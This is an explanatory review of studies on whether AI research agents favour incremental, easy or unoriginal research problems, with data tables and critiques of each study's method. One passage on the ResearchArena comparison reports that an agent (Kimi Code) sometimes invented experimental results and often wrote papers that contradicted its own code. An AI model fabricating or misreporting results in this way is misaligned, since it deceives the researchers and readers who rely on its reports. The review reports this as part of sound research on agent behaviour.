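# Bias toward incremental and easy problems in research directions chosen by AI

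## When is an AI's choice of research problem too small?

An AI research agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools (code, literature search, computers) and carries out steps of research on its own. In their survey *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) count a system as one only if it selects the next action itself, without a human, within at least one stage of the work. This excludes a chatbot that somebody prompts step by step. Most of the agents discussed here do machine learning research, where an experiment is a program and usually needs no laboratory.

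An AI agent combines a language model with a scaffold (also called a harness), the software that supplies prompts, tools, memory and the order of steps. Developers first train the model to predict text, which produces a base model. Post-training, often on human or automated ratings, then turns the base model into an assistant or agent. A habit in how an agent picks problems could come from the scaffold or from either stage of training.

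In *The Agentic Scientist*, Ha (2026) writes that fully autonomous agents suffer from a "limited ideation radius" and "myopic hill-climbing". Ideation means proposing research questions and methods before any experiment runs. Hill-climbing means repeatedly making a change and keeping it only if the score improves. Ha is saying that agents stay close to known work and pursue the next small gain. This claim appears in the opening of a paper that presents a new system as the solution, so it is a practitioner's impression rather than a measurement.

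How much a bias toward small problems matters depends on how far people let agents set the direction of research. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) treats this as a scale, from making operational decisions in service of human goals to choosing research directions independently. It cites figures from Anthropic, according to which the company's model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work and is fully autonomous in no measured part of it. These aggregate shares don't show how often "leading" a piece of work includes choosing the problem.

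### The AI Scientist, from idea to review

The running example here is The AI Scientist, a system built by the Tokyo company Sakana AI with university partners. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026, *Nature*) describes its four phases.

In The AI Scientist, a person first names a subfield of machine learning. The model then builds an archive of ideas, writing a hypothesis and an experimental plan for each. In one of the system's two modes, it also scores each idea out of ten for interestingness, novelty and feasibility. The system then checks for novelty by searching Semantic Scholar, a database of papers, and discards ideas that are too similar to published work. Ding and colleagues examined 24 runnable systems and found that only 38% report any method of verifying novelty.

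In the second phase, the system writes code, runs the experiments, fixes crashes and keeps notes. In the third, it fills in a conference paper template section by section and searches for works to cite. Finally, a separate component, the Automated Reviewer, produces five reviews under the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and merges them into one verdict. Lu and colleagues compared these verdicts with real conference decisions. The Automated Reviewer's balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on accepted and rejected papers) was 69% for papers from years that the model might have seen in training and 66% for later ones. Human reviewers scored 66% in a 2021 consistency experiment, though on a different set of papers.

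The two modes differ in where the experiments start. In the template-based mode, people give the agent a working program to modify. Sakana AI began the project this way, with a simple training run as the template. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu et al., 2024), the report on that first release, gives the example of a small language model trained on Shakespeare's works in a few minutes. A finished paper cost less than $15. The researchers kept the experiments small to save computing power and did not regard the size as a limit of the method.

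In the template-free mode, the system writes its own first program. It starts from a proposal that resembles a paper's abstract, runs many variants of the experiment in parallel, extends the promising ones and carries the best version forward. The search has four stages, starting with a working prototype and ending with ablations, which alter or remove one component to see what it contributed. One experiment may run for an hour, and the whole process takes from several hours to more than 15.

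The "template-free" mode still restricts which ideas the model can propose. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) print the prompts for both modes in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, a version of the same article that lists its authors in a different order. In the template-based mode, the developers ask for ideas that the model can "feasibly investigate with the code provided" and rule out additional datasets. In the template-free mode, they encourage the model to be very creative but require that the work start from the existing codebase and cost no more than an academic lab could afford.

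Lu and colleagues also submitted three of the system's template-free manuscripts to a workshop at ICLR 2025, another leading conference. The human reviewers knew that some submissions came from AI but not which ones. One manuscript received an average score of 6.33, above the workshop's acceptance threshold, and Lu and colleagues withdrew it as agreed beforehand. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, and people had filtered the system's output at each stage. Lu and colleagues judged that none of the three would have met the main conference's standard, and they list naive or underdeveloped ideas among the system's common failures.

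### How much freedom the agent had

A small project means something different when the agent chose it from all of science than when somebody assigned it. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) separates autonomy into who chooses the scientific objective, who chooses the next experiment, who handles the physical work and who decides whether the evidence supports the claim. A platform can, for example, choose its own measurement locations while people keep its mission fixed. Nearly all the studies fit one of four degrees of freedom in choosing the problem.

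The tightest assignment is to raise a fixed score. The score usually comes from a benchmark, a shared dataset and scoring rule that researchers use to compare methods. In Karpathy's autoresearch, an agent repeatedly edits the training code of a small language model, and an automatic test measures each version. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, find that most recent work on autonomous AI research has this form, and *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (2026) likewise objects that developers design systems this way. An agent that spends all day making small changes under these conditions is following instructions. Even if the benchmark is saturated, meaning that existing methods already score so high that researchers learn little from further gains, the fault lies with whoever picked it.

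Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model usage per question, and had the papers' own authors grade the results. Although the questions were fixed, the agents decided which hypotheses to test, what data to use, and when to give up on an approach, so they could still swap a hard version of a question for an easy one.

With a fixed area, people choose the field and the agent writes its own question within it. The AI Scientist works this way, as do systems that start from seed literature, the papers given to a system as its starting point for new ideas. The largest trial of this kind ran for twelve weeks in 2026 with 936 agents from 35 laboratories. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) reports that human operators set the topics and budgets and left the research to the agents. Times Higher Education covered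 the trial in *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026). Any lack of novelty in the agents' work was within topics that people had chosen.

Free choice is the rarest condition, and the existing examples only approach it. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, separates three decisions: who sets the area, who formulates and selects the question, and who picks which outputs the public sees. In Fujimura's own system, a person sets the area in a sentence or two, the agent does the rest, and Fujimura reports every run in the evaluation. Full reporting matters because if developers run a system fifty times and show only the three boldest papers, readers learn little about what it usually chooses. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes an agent that finds its own open problem, but the default goal admits only problems whose best known result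 is an object or number that a program can check exactly, which excludes most of empirical science before the agent makes any choice.

Most studies cover the first three conditions, so their findings are better evidence of how agents behave when assigned a research area than of what they would do without one.

### Incremental, tractable, unoriginal

Critics who call an agent's project "small" may mean that it is incremental, tractable or unoriginal. Incremental work keeps an existing research question and changes or recombines known methods. A tractable problem is likely to yield a reportable result with the code, data and time available. Unoriginal work repeats what someone has already done. People confuse these properties because they often occur together, but each can occur without the others.

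Incremental, easy and unoriginal are different properties of a research problem. Adding a term to a standard training objective is incremental, but it may be original if nobody has tried that term. A new question that an agent can answer in an afternoon with public data is easy without being incremental. Improving a heavily studied method by another half a percent can be incremental and very hard. An agent can also spend a week on an ambitious theory that turns out to have been published in the 1990s.

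Work can be both original and incremental. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, for example, one agent's paper received 3 out of 4 for originality but 2 out of 6 overall, a clear rejection. The summary of the expert comments on originality mentions new datasets and some new methods, built primarily on prior work.

Because of this distinction, a novelty check can also filter out unoriginal ideas while leaving most incremental ones in place. Yamada and colleagues' prompts tell the model to be a harsh critic and to ensure a sufficient contribution, but the final decision depends on whether the search has found a paper with significant overlap. A trivial variation can therefore pass if no one has published it.

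Feasibility needs similar care, since a system can reward it or only require a minimum. Fujimura has the agent score candidate questions on seven axes but select by the total of five: impact, novelty, non-obviousness, generality and unpredictability. If feasibility counted toward the total, a dull, safe question could beat an important, difficult one. The agent must narrow and rescore any candidate with a very low feasibility score, but above that floor, higher feasibility gives a candidate no advantage.

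### Why a small problem is often the right one

Much good research is small on purpose. An experimenter who changes one thing in a known method can compare the new result with the old one, and any difference has few possible causes. Little is lost if the experiment fails, and a small pilot can show that a large project would be a waste. Small experiments are also easier for other people to check. Maier reports that most experiments in the trial with 936 agents used freely downloadable language models of at most 14 billion parameters, so that anyone could verify a result by running the code.

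Recognizing when a problem is too small is difficult, and it requires what researchers call research taste, or judgment about which problems and experiments are worth doing. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, holds that human scientists remain better than machines at identifying questions that are "important rather than merely tractable". This is an opinion, though it carries weight because King built some of the first robot scientists. Even a chooser with perfect judgment might pick the tractable question, as some arithmetic shows.

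Take an invented example with two projects, A and B. The numbers come from no study.

| | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 80% | 5% |
| Value of a success | 1 | 40 |
| Cost of one attempt | 1 | 2 |
| Expected value per unit of cost | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Attempts that a budget of 10 buys | 10 | 5 |
| Chance of at least one success with that budget | over 99.99% | about 23% |

The expected value per unit of cost is the chance of success times the value, divided by the cost. This is 0.80 × 1 / 1 = 0.8 for A and 0.05 × 40 / 2 = 1.0 for B, so B is the better use of money on average. But a budget of 10 covers five attempts at B, and if they are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

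Suppose an agent gets one attempt and is graded on whether it hands in a successful paper. It should choose A, which succeeds four times in five, over B, which succeeds one time in twenty. A funder who pays for many agents should choose B. With a budget of 1,000, the funder can buy 500 attempts at B and expect 25 successes, worth 1,000 in total, while the same money spent on A would return about 800. B would return less than that if it produced fewer than 20 successes, but this happens only about 13% of the time.

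The funder's case for B depends on two assumptions. The first is that B has a 5% chance of success. At 4% the projects tie at 0.8, and at 3% B is clearly worse, but hardly anybody can estimate the odds of a long shot to within a percentage point. The second is that the 500 attempts are independent. Five hundred copies of one model may all miss the same thing, and then the funder has bought far fewer than 500 separate chances. Caution about B can therefore be sensible even for someone with plenty of money.

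So a preference for A is a bias only relative to some standard, and there are two reasonable ones. One is what human scientists choose. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) uses this standard, comparing AI-generated ideas with later human papers that cite at least one of the same seed papers. Researchers can measure this difference, but human scientists also need finished papers and may lean toward A for the same reason the agent does. An agent that matched them exactly could therefore still be choosing problems too small for the funder.

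The other comparison is with what the agent's principal, the person or organisation it works for, would want. This is closer to what people usually mean when they call a problem too small, but it is harder to apply because principals rarely say how much risk they would accept. In the template-free mode of The AI Scientist, the developers ask for high-impact ideas that are also within an academic lab's means, but they don't say how to trade one against the other. If both A and B were within those means, either choice would satisfy the prompt.

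## What do AI systems propose when asked for new ideas?

When people give an AI system a few papers and ask for a new idea, it usually keeps the papers' question and changes the method. The largest study of this tendency is *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, by Yixuan Tang and Yi Yang. Its first version covered only AI and machine learning, but the later version covers 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas across 12 fields, from medicine to sociology.

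### One idea from five papers

Tang and Yang sorted papers into areas by their reference lists, on the assumption that papers citing the same earlier work study related problems. They drew 11,520 sets of five papers from these areas. Each set had one anchor paper from 2020 to 2025 and four related ones. They gave an AI system the five titles and abstracts and asked it for one research idea.

Tang and Yang ran every set through five scaffolds. The simplest, zero-shot, prompts the model once for a novel and feasible idea. The idea stage of The AI Scientist adds rounds of literature search and self-criticism. ResearchAgent proposes a problem, then a method, then an experiment, and keeps the versions its automated validators score highest. In Agent Laboratory, the model plays a postdoc and a PhD student who develop a plan through conversation. Co-Scientist, which Tang and Yang rebuilt from its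 published description, generates competing hypotheses and ranks them in a tournament.

Four open-weight models with 8 to 35 billion parameters ran on every set in every scaffold. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 cost more to run, so it had only 2,400 runs, all on sets from 2022. About 94% of all runs produced a usable idea.

One set of five papers concerned graph neural networks, which learn from networks of linked items such as the atoms in a molecule. One paper used random walks through the network, one used a technique called polynomial attention, and one predicted a matrix of relations between labels. The zero-shot scaffold proposed "PolyWalker", which replaces a component of the random-walk paper's model with polynomial attention. ResearchAgent proposed "PolyWalk-LR", which combines random walks, polynomial attention and a label matrix in one model. The other three scaffolds also proposed new ways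 to build a graph network.

### How far the ideas range

To compare thousands of such ideas with human papers, Tang and Yang had a language model extract the research question and method from each text, so that differences in format would not count as differences in content. An embedding model then turned each extract into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that extracts with similar content have vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine distance between two vectors is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles.

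| Measure | Calculation | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Average cosine distance between all pairs in the same area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Distance from the seed literature | Cosine distance to the average of the five seed papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Coverage of next year's topics | Share of the field's most frequent keywords in the following year that also occur in the group | 28.5% | 36.5% |
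| Potential impact | Citation score, relative to area and year | 0.387 | 0.492 |

For breadth, the human papers come from the same research area. For the other measures, they are later papers that cite at least one of the five.

The AI ideas have less breadth than the human papers, as they are about 7% closer together. Tang and Yang checked this by measuring how far each text lies from the centre of its area, and the AI ideas were also closer to the centre (0.340 against 0.362). This check adds little, because the two calculations are nearly the same for vectors of length 1. If the average of the vectors has length L, their mean distance from the centre is 1 − L and their mean distance from each other is about 1 − L². Distances of 0.340 and 0.362 from the centre therefore correspond to breadths of roughly 0.56 and 0.59, which are almost the values in the table. Breadth also differs from resemblance,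 which is why *IdeaTaste* (2026) scores the two separately. Every idea in a group can resemble some human paper while the group as a whole covers only a small part of the area.

The gap in distance from the seed literature is larger, about 21%, but the study's design explains some of it. An idea that blends five papers will almost automatically lie near their average, while a human paper counts as follow-on work if it cites just one of the five, perhaps in passing. This loose definition of follow-on work can't be the whole explanation. The first version of the study required at least two citations and still found the AI ideas closer to the seed papers, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 against 0.88 for the human papers.

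Blending also reduces breadth, since averages of five papers vary less than single papers do. The breadth and distance results are therefore partly the same finding.

The four scaffolds that search the literature proposed ideas further from the seed papers than the zero-shot scaffold, which has no search tool, but they did not do substantially better on next year's topics or on impact. The zero-shot ideas had an average impact score of 0.423, compared with 0.411 to 0.427 for the other four. The scaffolds differ in more than search, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of search, but it suggests that an agent can read more widely without picking more consequential topics.

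For the coverage measure, a language model extracts keywords from every text, and Tang and Yang treat the most frequent 10% in the following year as that year's frontier. They consider the gap conservative because the models may have seen the later papers in training, which should help them. But the researchers who wrote the follow-on papers could read work that appeared after the seed year, while the agents' searches stopped at that year, which biases the comparison the other way. An agent can also miss next year's popular topics either because its ideas are stale or because they are unusual, and only the breadth and distance results point to staleness.

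### Would anybody cite these ideas?

The impact measure is the weakest of the four. Nobody has carried out the AI ideas, so they have no citations, and Tang and Yang use the 20 most similar human papers in the same area instead. They take the logarithm of each paper's citation count (plus one), subtract the average for papers from that area and year, and average the results. A score of 0.387 is 21% lower than 0.492, but a difference of 0.105 in natural logarithms means only about 10% fewer citations.

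Similar papers are also a poor guide to a paper's success. Tang and Yang tried the method on 16,500 human papers whose citations they knew, and the correlation between predicted and actual rank was 0.155, where 1 would be perfect. According to the notes to their results, the human score of 0.492 is the papers' true citation score, but the formula in the supplement would use similar papers to score both groups. If the notes are right, the comparison is uneven because only the AI ideas were scored from similar papers. Averaging over loosely related papers pulls high scores toward the middle, so AI ideas could score lower than well-cited human papers even if they were just as promising.

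The overall figure of 0.387 also seems inconsistent with the breakdown, since all five scaffolds average above 0.41. With those figures, the shortfall is between 13% and 17%.

Mathematics was a partial exception. Its AI ideas were about as varied as the human papers, and the impact scores of the two were statistically indistinguishable, but the AI ideas still stayed closer to the seed papers and covered fewer of the following year's topics. Computer science, which includes most of the research discussed here, had the largest impact gap of the 12 fields.

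GPT-5.4 was the only model to match human papers on impact, with 0.472 against 0.464. It was also the narrowest of the five models, with an average distance of 0.303 from the centre of an area. A better model may choose more promising topics and still keep choosing the same ones. This evidence is only suggestive, since it comes from 2,400 runs from a single year.

### New methods for old questions

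Tang and Yang also compared each idea's question and method with those in its five seed papers. Only 10.5% of the ideas had a research question that was not in the seed papers, while 90.4% had a method that was not. This is the most direct evidence that agents produce incremental work, because it measures new questions separately from new methods. A method missing from those five papers may still appear elsewhere in the literature.

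The pattern was strongest in engineering and the natural sciences, where the ideas almost always kept an existing question. In sociology and business, the ideas introduced new questions much more often and new methods less often. Tang and Yang connect this difference with the social and commercial events that keep raising new problems in those fields.

As a check, three language models independently judged whether each idea had a new question or a new method. For 74% of the ideas, all three agreed on whether the question was new. The 26% on which they disagreed is larger than the 10.5% counted as asking a new question, so the exact share is uncertain. Still, errors would have to be very common to close a gap between 10% and 90%.

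A bigger problem is that Tang and Yang applied this test only to AI ideas, so there is no human rate to compare with. Many human papers also address an existing question, and if only 15% of follow-on papers addressed a new one, the AI rate of 10.5% would be unremarkable.

The prompts may also contribute to this bias. ResearchAgent's prompt describes the main seed paper as the study "you aim to enhance or build upon" and instructs the model to keep it as the focal point, so a model that keeps the paper's question is partly following instructions. Agent Laboratory's prompt calls for an idea "unlike anything seen before" but also for "a very simple experiment".

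### Larger models and a human comparison

In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) compared AI ideas with human ones and tested larger models. They started from 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences. For each paper, a language model identified four to eight earlier papers that had probably inspired it. The researchers then gave the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers to nine models and asked for a new idea, so that the human and AI ideas had roughly the same starting point. Another model sorted every idea by motivation and type of method, with seven categories for each.

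The AI ideas focused on connecting existing work far more often than the human ideas did. Depending on the model, 47.1% to 64.2% of the AI ideas were motivated by a need to link separate literatures, methods or kinds of evidence, compared with 12.1% of the human ideas. Synthesis of existing approaches was the main method in 22.5% to 38.7% of the AI ideas and 5.1% of the human ones. Human researchers spread their work more evenly over other kinds of contribution, such as explaining a result, building a measuring tool or exposing a failure.

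Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest to the human mix of motivations, yet more than a third of its ideas would have to change category to match that mix. Chen and colleagues tested a larger and a smaller version of three model families, and in each family the larger version drew on a slightly narrower range of motivations. These findings make it harder to attribute Tang and Yang's results to small models. Neither study includes models released after mid-2026, so the newest systems could behave differently.

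The stronger models combined lines of work with some care. The model that sorted the ideas also rated them, and it flagged only 0.1% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's ideas as superficial combinations. It gave Claude's ideas 2.60 out of 3 for identifying a precise obstacle, slightly above the 2.56 for human ideas. A single proposal to connect two lines of work can be good, and the narrowness only appears across hundreds of proposals.

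Anchoring remains a problem in this study. The prompt told the models to look for gaps across the papers in front of them, which encourages proposals that connect those papers. The human authors had no such instruction and had read far more than eight abstracts. A fairer test would give people the same abstracts and prompt.

Both studies also compare raw AI ideas with finished papers. A finished paper comes from an idea that researchers kept after reconsidering it and running months of experiments, and its question may have changed along the way. Often it has also passed peer review. The AI ideas were filtered only by the scaffolds' own scoring, if at all. The extra filtering of human ideas could make them look more varied than they are at the brainstorming stage, or less varied if reviewers reject unusual work. Studies in which experts rate fresh ideas from both humans and AI avoid this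 problem, but they assess each idea individually rather than the range of the whole group.

### Hypotheses for scientists' own puzzles

In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had scientists judge ideas that AI models derived from the scientists' own papers. The team collected 121,640 preprints (papers posted online, usually before peer review), of which 68% came from biology, 20% from medicine and the rest from chemistry and the social sciences. A language model extracted from each preprint a scientific puzzle, the factual background and the authors' hypotheses.

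Bao and colleagues gave 26 models only a puzzle and its background, after discarding cases in which this material gave away the human answer. One puzzle concerns small loans to groups whose members are all liable if one defaults. These loans have higher repayment rates than loans to similar individuals, and the human hypothesis is that group members monitor and pressure each other. Because people chose the puzzles, the study measures only how adventurous the models are in answering them.

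Each author then received five AI hypotheses, chosen to be as different from each other as possible, and rated each one from 1 to 9 on novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and the author's willingness to adopt it. Of the 112,101 scientists invited, 6,749 took part, and 5,259 of those supplied the 25,139 sets of ratings. The 6% response rate is low, but respondents did not differ noticeably from the other invitees in age, publications, citations or earlier use of AI.

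Non-reasoning models, which answer without first working through the problem at length, gave hypotheses that resembled each other more than they resembled the scientists'. Reasoning models' hypotheses differed more from each other, from those of non-reasoning models and from the scientists'. Model size alone did not explain the difference. Part of this comparison relies on reducing the vectors to two or three dimensions, which distorts distances, though two reduction methods gave the same result. Bao and colleagues could not firmly conclude whether reasoning models' hypotheses are as varied as people's.

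Chen and colleagues found that with reasoning switched on, the share of ideas from the small model Qwen3-8B flagged as superficial combinations fell from 20.6% to 11.0%. Reasoning may therefore remove some of the most mechanical proposals.

It did not make the models propose null hypotheses, which claim that something has no effect or that two groups do not differ. For the loans, a null hypothesis would be that shared liability makes no difference to repayment. Scientists seldom propose such hypotheses, but all 26 models, including two that search the web, did so even less often. Bao and colleagues suspect that the models have learned from a literature in which null results rarely appear. Their detector looks for explicit wording such as "no effect", so it could miss doubts expressed more subtly. The lack of null hypotheses matters because they can challenge the assumption behind a question,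 while proposing another mechanism accepts it.

### What the scientists preferred

The scientists were cautious too. With the other ratings held constant, one extra point for probability raised their willingness to adopt an idea by 0.31 points, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. They also preferred hypotheses that resembled their own, even though they rated those as less novel.

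The preference for probable ideas was stronger in biology and medicine than in the social sciences. Bao and colleagues attribute this to the high cost of a failed experiment in the life sciences. Highly cited researchers were less willing to adopt AI ideas, especially in the social sciences, although they did not rate the ideas lower in quality. Social scientists gave the AI ideas the lowest ratings for novelty, feasibility and probability.

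These scientists leaned toward the idea more likely to succeed, even though they risked nothing by saying in a survey that they would pursue a bold one. An AI system that learned to match their preferences would also lean toward safe projects, like A in the earlier example.

### Can a program recognise a novel idea?

Bao and colleagues used the ratings to test automatic measures of an idea's quality, and the results are relevant to Tang and Yang's method. They took pairs of hypotheses that the same scientist had rated differently for novelty and checked whether each measure picked the one rated higher. The embedding distance between a hypothesis and its background did about as well as chance, as did counts of unusual word combinations and several more elaborate methods.

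Language models judging ideas did no better when they scored them individually, partly because they often gave both ideas in a pair the same middling score. Across all the ratings, the correlation between their scores and the scientists' never exceeded 0.35. A model that Bao and colleagues trained on the scientists' ratings picked the more novel idea in 69% of biology pairs, so expert judgments of novelty contain a pattern that a program can learn.

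*Navigating Ideation Space* (2026) reports slightly more favorable results for embeddings. The best of three standard embedding models it tested had a correlation of 0.333 with expert novelty scores, and the worst had 0.157. Even the best model left nearly 90% of the variation in expert scores unexplained.

Embedding distance is thus a poor guide to whether a particular idea is novel, and it doesn't measure importance at all. A nonsensical theory can be far from the existing literature. Tang and Yang's results are more reliable because they compare averages over many thousands of ideas, which largely cancels out random errors but not systematic ones. For example, if the language model that extracts questions and methods describes AI proposals in more uniform terms than human papers, the AI ideas will look closer together than they are. Chen and colleagues sort ideas into categories, so their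 results don't depend on embedding distances, and they find the same tendency to recombine existing work.

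## What do agents study when they set the question themselves?

In most studies of AI ideas, the agent starts from papers that someone else picked. A few studies instead give it a broad area, or none, and let it choose its own question and develop it into a finished paper. The most detailed record of these choices comes from Fujimura, who developed a system over 13 runs, changed the instructions along the way, and listed what the agent considered in each run.

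### How one sentence moves the topic

In the first run, the instructions named no field and gave no procedure for choosing a question. The agent wrote down two candidates, both mathematical. It chose a calculation for a variant of the birthday problem (the chance that two people in a group share a birthday) and finished in about 12 minutes, though it had three hours. This is the closest any of these studies comes to a free choice, and the agent picked something small and easy, but it is only one run.

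For the next nine runs, Fujimura set the field to computer science. The agent mostly chose to study computer systems and tools for AI, such as caches and document retrieval. Small changes in the wording of the instructions went along with large changes in topic. When the instructions welcomed "problems of the AI era", 17 of 27 candidates in two runs concerned AI or its tools. When the instructions named future research agents as the readers, 31 of 37 candidates concerned the behaviour of language models or the practice of research. In another run, the instructions limited the run's storage and computing, and 7 of 15 candidates concerned compression, storage, caching or deduplication. The agent apparently took these topics from the limits it was working under.

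Fujimura then removed the field and added a sentence suggesting themes such as societal problems that open data could reveal. In the next run, 14 of 15 candidates concerned society or the environment, and the agent studied the monitoring of PFAS, a group of long-lasting chemicals, in drinking water. The effect of the added sentence is uncertain because Fujimura changed other instructions at the same time and never removed the field without adding the sentence. In other runs, the model changed too.

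### Five questions from the same agent

The final system uses OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol in a standard coding tool on a laptop. A 7,300-word instruction document keeps the hint about societal problems but names no specific topic. The agent has 12 hours to write a draft, and no experiment may run longer than 30 minutes.

To find a question, the agent first records the three ideas that come most readily and gives them a low score for non-obviousness. It then lists at least six technologies that became possible around 2024 or later and, for each one, looks for decisions outside computer science that the technology could help someone make. From these it writes at least 12 more questions. It revises or drops a question if the new technology isn't essential to it, if someone has already applied that technology to the same problem, if the answer follows from definitions, or if the answer can't be checked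 against public data. It also drops questions that need unavailable technology or whose answers wouldn't change anyone's decision.

The agent searches for earlier work on its five best candidate questions and runs short feasibility tests on three of them. A second model, GPT-6 Astra, then criticises all five without seeing their scores. In all five final runs, the agent changed how it made its comparisons or measurements in response to this criticism, but it never changed which question it chose.

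Two other models, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder, each reviewed every finished paper twice and scored it from 1 to 10 by the standards for a full paper at a strong venue.

| Question | Main answer | Gemini | Muse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can annual satellite data detect one-year changes in US tree cover? | The corrections tested did not consistently help | 5, 5 | 4, 3 |
| How much do published forecasts reveal about the chance of several places passing a temperature threshold together? | Forecasts for single places leave wide bounds | 6, 6 | 4, 4 |
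| Does revisiting the same locations help track crop diversity in Switzerland? | It beat using new locations, but predicting no change did better still | 6, 5 | 4, 5 |
| How does the choice of training points affect the mapping of small wetlands? | Satellite embeddings found more wetlands in the main test, but the gain did not transfer reliably | 6, 5 | 5, 4 |
| Do satellite embeddings help match wetlands with similar water patterns? | No improvement established | 5, 5 | 4, 4 |

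Gemini rated all five papers good enough for a workshop. Muse gave that rating in three of its ten reviews and a borderline rating in the other seven. Gemini's novelty scores averaged 3.0 out of 5, and Muse's averaged 2.2. In 19 of the 20 reviews, the main answer was described as partly predictable from the study's design. Nobody has calibrated these scores against human decisions, and the reviews were not blind to the fact that an AI system had produced the papers.

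The agent kept returning to the same data, although none of the five papers tweaks a machine learning method to raise a benchmark score. It listed AlphaEarth, a set of satellite embeddings (numerical summaries of a year's images of each place), in all five runs and used it in most of the chosen studies. The last two papers also relied on the same US wetlands inventory. Fujimura traces this partly to the procedure, which requires a recent technology with public outputs and public data to check them against. In one run, the second-highest-scoring question was whether software that separates sounds preserves faint bird calls, but the agent dropped it because it could not get the software's model weights. Overall, the agent leaned more clearly toward tractable problems than toward incremental ones.

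### Three agents with different habits

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, compared the research that different agents produce when they choose the question, the method and the experiments. In their setup, ResearchArena, people chose 13 areas of computer science, including compiler optimization, computer vision and interpretability. Three agents each worked on every area three times, producing 117 papers at about $9 each.

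The guidelines for machine learning topics included a warning against ideas that were "too incremental". Agents were also told to look for gaps in the limitations sections of recent papers and to avoid projects that needed resources they didn't have. If an agent found that its idea was already published, it was supposed to consider whether it could improve the idea, combine it with something else or apply it to a new domain. This advice is sensible for a beginner, but it steers agents toward follow-on work.

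| Share of each agent's 39 papers | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New method | 46% | 13% | 79% |
| Empirical study | 46% | 87% | 10% |
| New benchmark | 8% | 0% | 10% |
| Too little experimental evidence | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Experiments departed from the plan | 18% | 21% | 33% |
| Paper contradicted its own code or results | 31% | 5% | 77% |

Zhang and colleagues describe these habits as research personas. Codex, the "empirical scientist", used titles such as "When Does Clarification Supervision Transfer to Formal Reasoning?" and often presented its work as a pilot study. Kimi Code, the "system builder", gave its methods names like CAGER and DU-VPT. Claude Code, the "full-stack researcher", divided its work evenly between methods and empirical studies. All three had the same areas and guidelines, so these differences must come from the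 models or the coding tools around them.

Planning more experiments did not make the research more ambitious. Kimi Code planned an average of 13.2 experiments per paper but often failed to run them properly and sometimes invented results. Codex planned an average of 5.7 and reported them far more faithfully. All three agents wrote their experiments almost entirely in Python, even for operating system design, where C or C++ would be more common.

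The reviewers also had weaknesses. An AI reviewer that read only the manuscripts gave Claude Code's papers an average score of 5.45, between its averages for rejected (5.34) and accepted (5.59) human papers at ICLR. Scores fell when AI reviewers could also inspect the code and logs, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that none of the 117 papers met the standard of a leading conference. They left novelty out of their own inspection because they considered it too subjective, so the inspection shows what kinds of paper the agents chose to write but not how many addressed a new question.

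Zhang and colleagues tested whether better hardware would help by repeating the eight areas that needed a graphics processor, using Codex on more powerful H100 chips. The average score from reviewers with access to the code fell from 4.51 to 4.26, and they concluded that computing power was not the bottleneck. However, the test covers only 24 new papers, all from Codex, which planned the fewest experiments of the agents. An agent that plans six experiments would benefit little from a faster machine. The scores also measure the quality of a paper rather than how ambitious its question is.

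### A thousand economics papers

The largest collection comes from the Autonomous Policy Evaluation project (APE) at the University of Zurich. People limited the research to evaluating public policies with public data. According to a summary of Social Catalyst Lab's *Project APE*, Claude Code generates the ideas and other models rank them.

Li (2026), in *The Ideation Bottleneck*, examined 912 APE papers and found that 74% used difference-in-differences, a research design that compares how an outcome changed in places that adopted a policy with how it changed in places that did not. Only 24% of 41 human papers from two leading journals used it. Li notes that APE searches for natural experiments and sudden policy changes, which suit this design, so the operators' setup probably explains some of the concentration.

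None of the evaluations of APE described here, including Li's, counts how many papers asked a new question. Li's closest measure uses a model trained on publication decisions to sort short descriptions of the ideas into four tiers. The model put 10.4% of the AI papers in the "fair" tier, meaning incremental extensions of known findings, and 1.5% in the tier below. It put no human papers in either. But the model learned to predict the prestige of the journal, and every human paper had already passed review at a prestigious one, so ordinary working papers would make a fairer comparison.

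Li also attributes 71% of the quality gap between AI and human papers to ideas and 29% to execution. These shares come from dividing each standardized gap (2.23 for ideas and 0.90 for execution) by their sum. Squaring the gaps first, as is usual for shares of variance, would raise the share for ideas to 86%. Ideas account for more of the gap either way, but the exact split means little because it depends on the method.

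An AI verifier separately checked 1,000 APE papers and found errors in all of them, with at least one severe error in 842, according to a report in The Economist quoted by Cowen (2026) in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*. The check did not measure novelty, but a bold question is worth little if the analysis is wrong.

### A conference for AI authors

Agents4Science 2025 required an AI system to be the main author of every paper. In *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025) sorted the 253 complete submissions by topic. AI and machine learning made up 64.3%, followed by mathematics with 15 papers and physics with 10. The organisers do not report what share posed a new question.

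These topics are weak evidence of what agents would choose, because people could be co-authors and were more involved in developing hypotheses than in analysing data or writing. Only 23.3% of submissions reported that AI did at least 95% of the work at every stage. Some authors complained that the AI lacked creativity, and one wrote that it struggled to go "beyond the templates it had been given".

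### Whole fields and no stopping point

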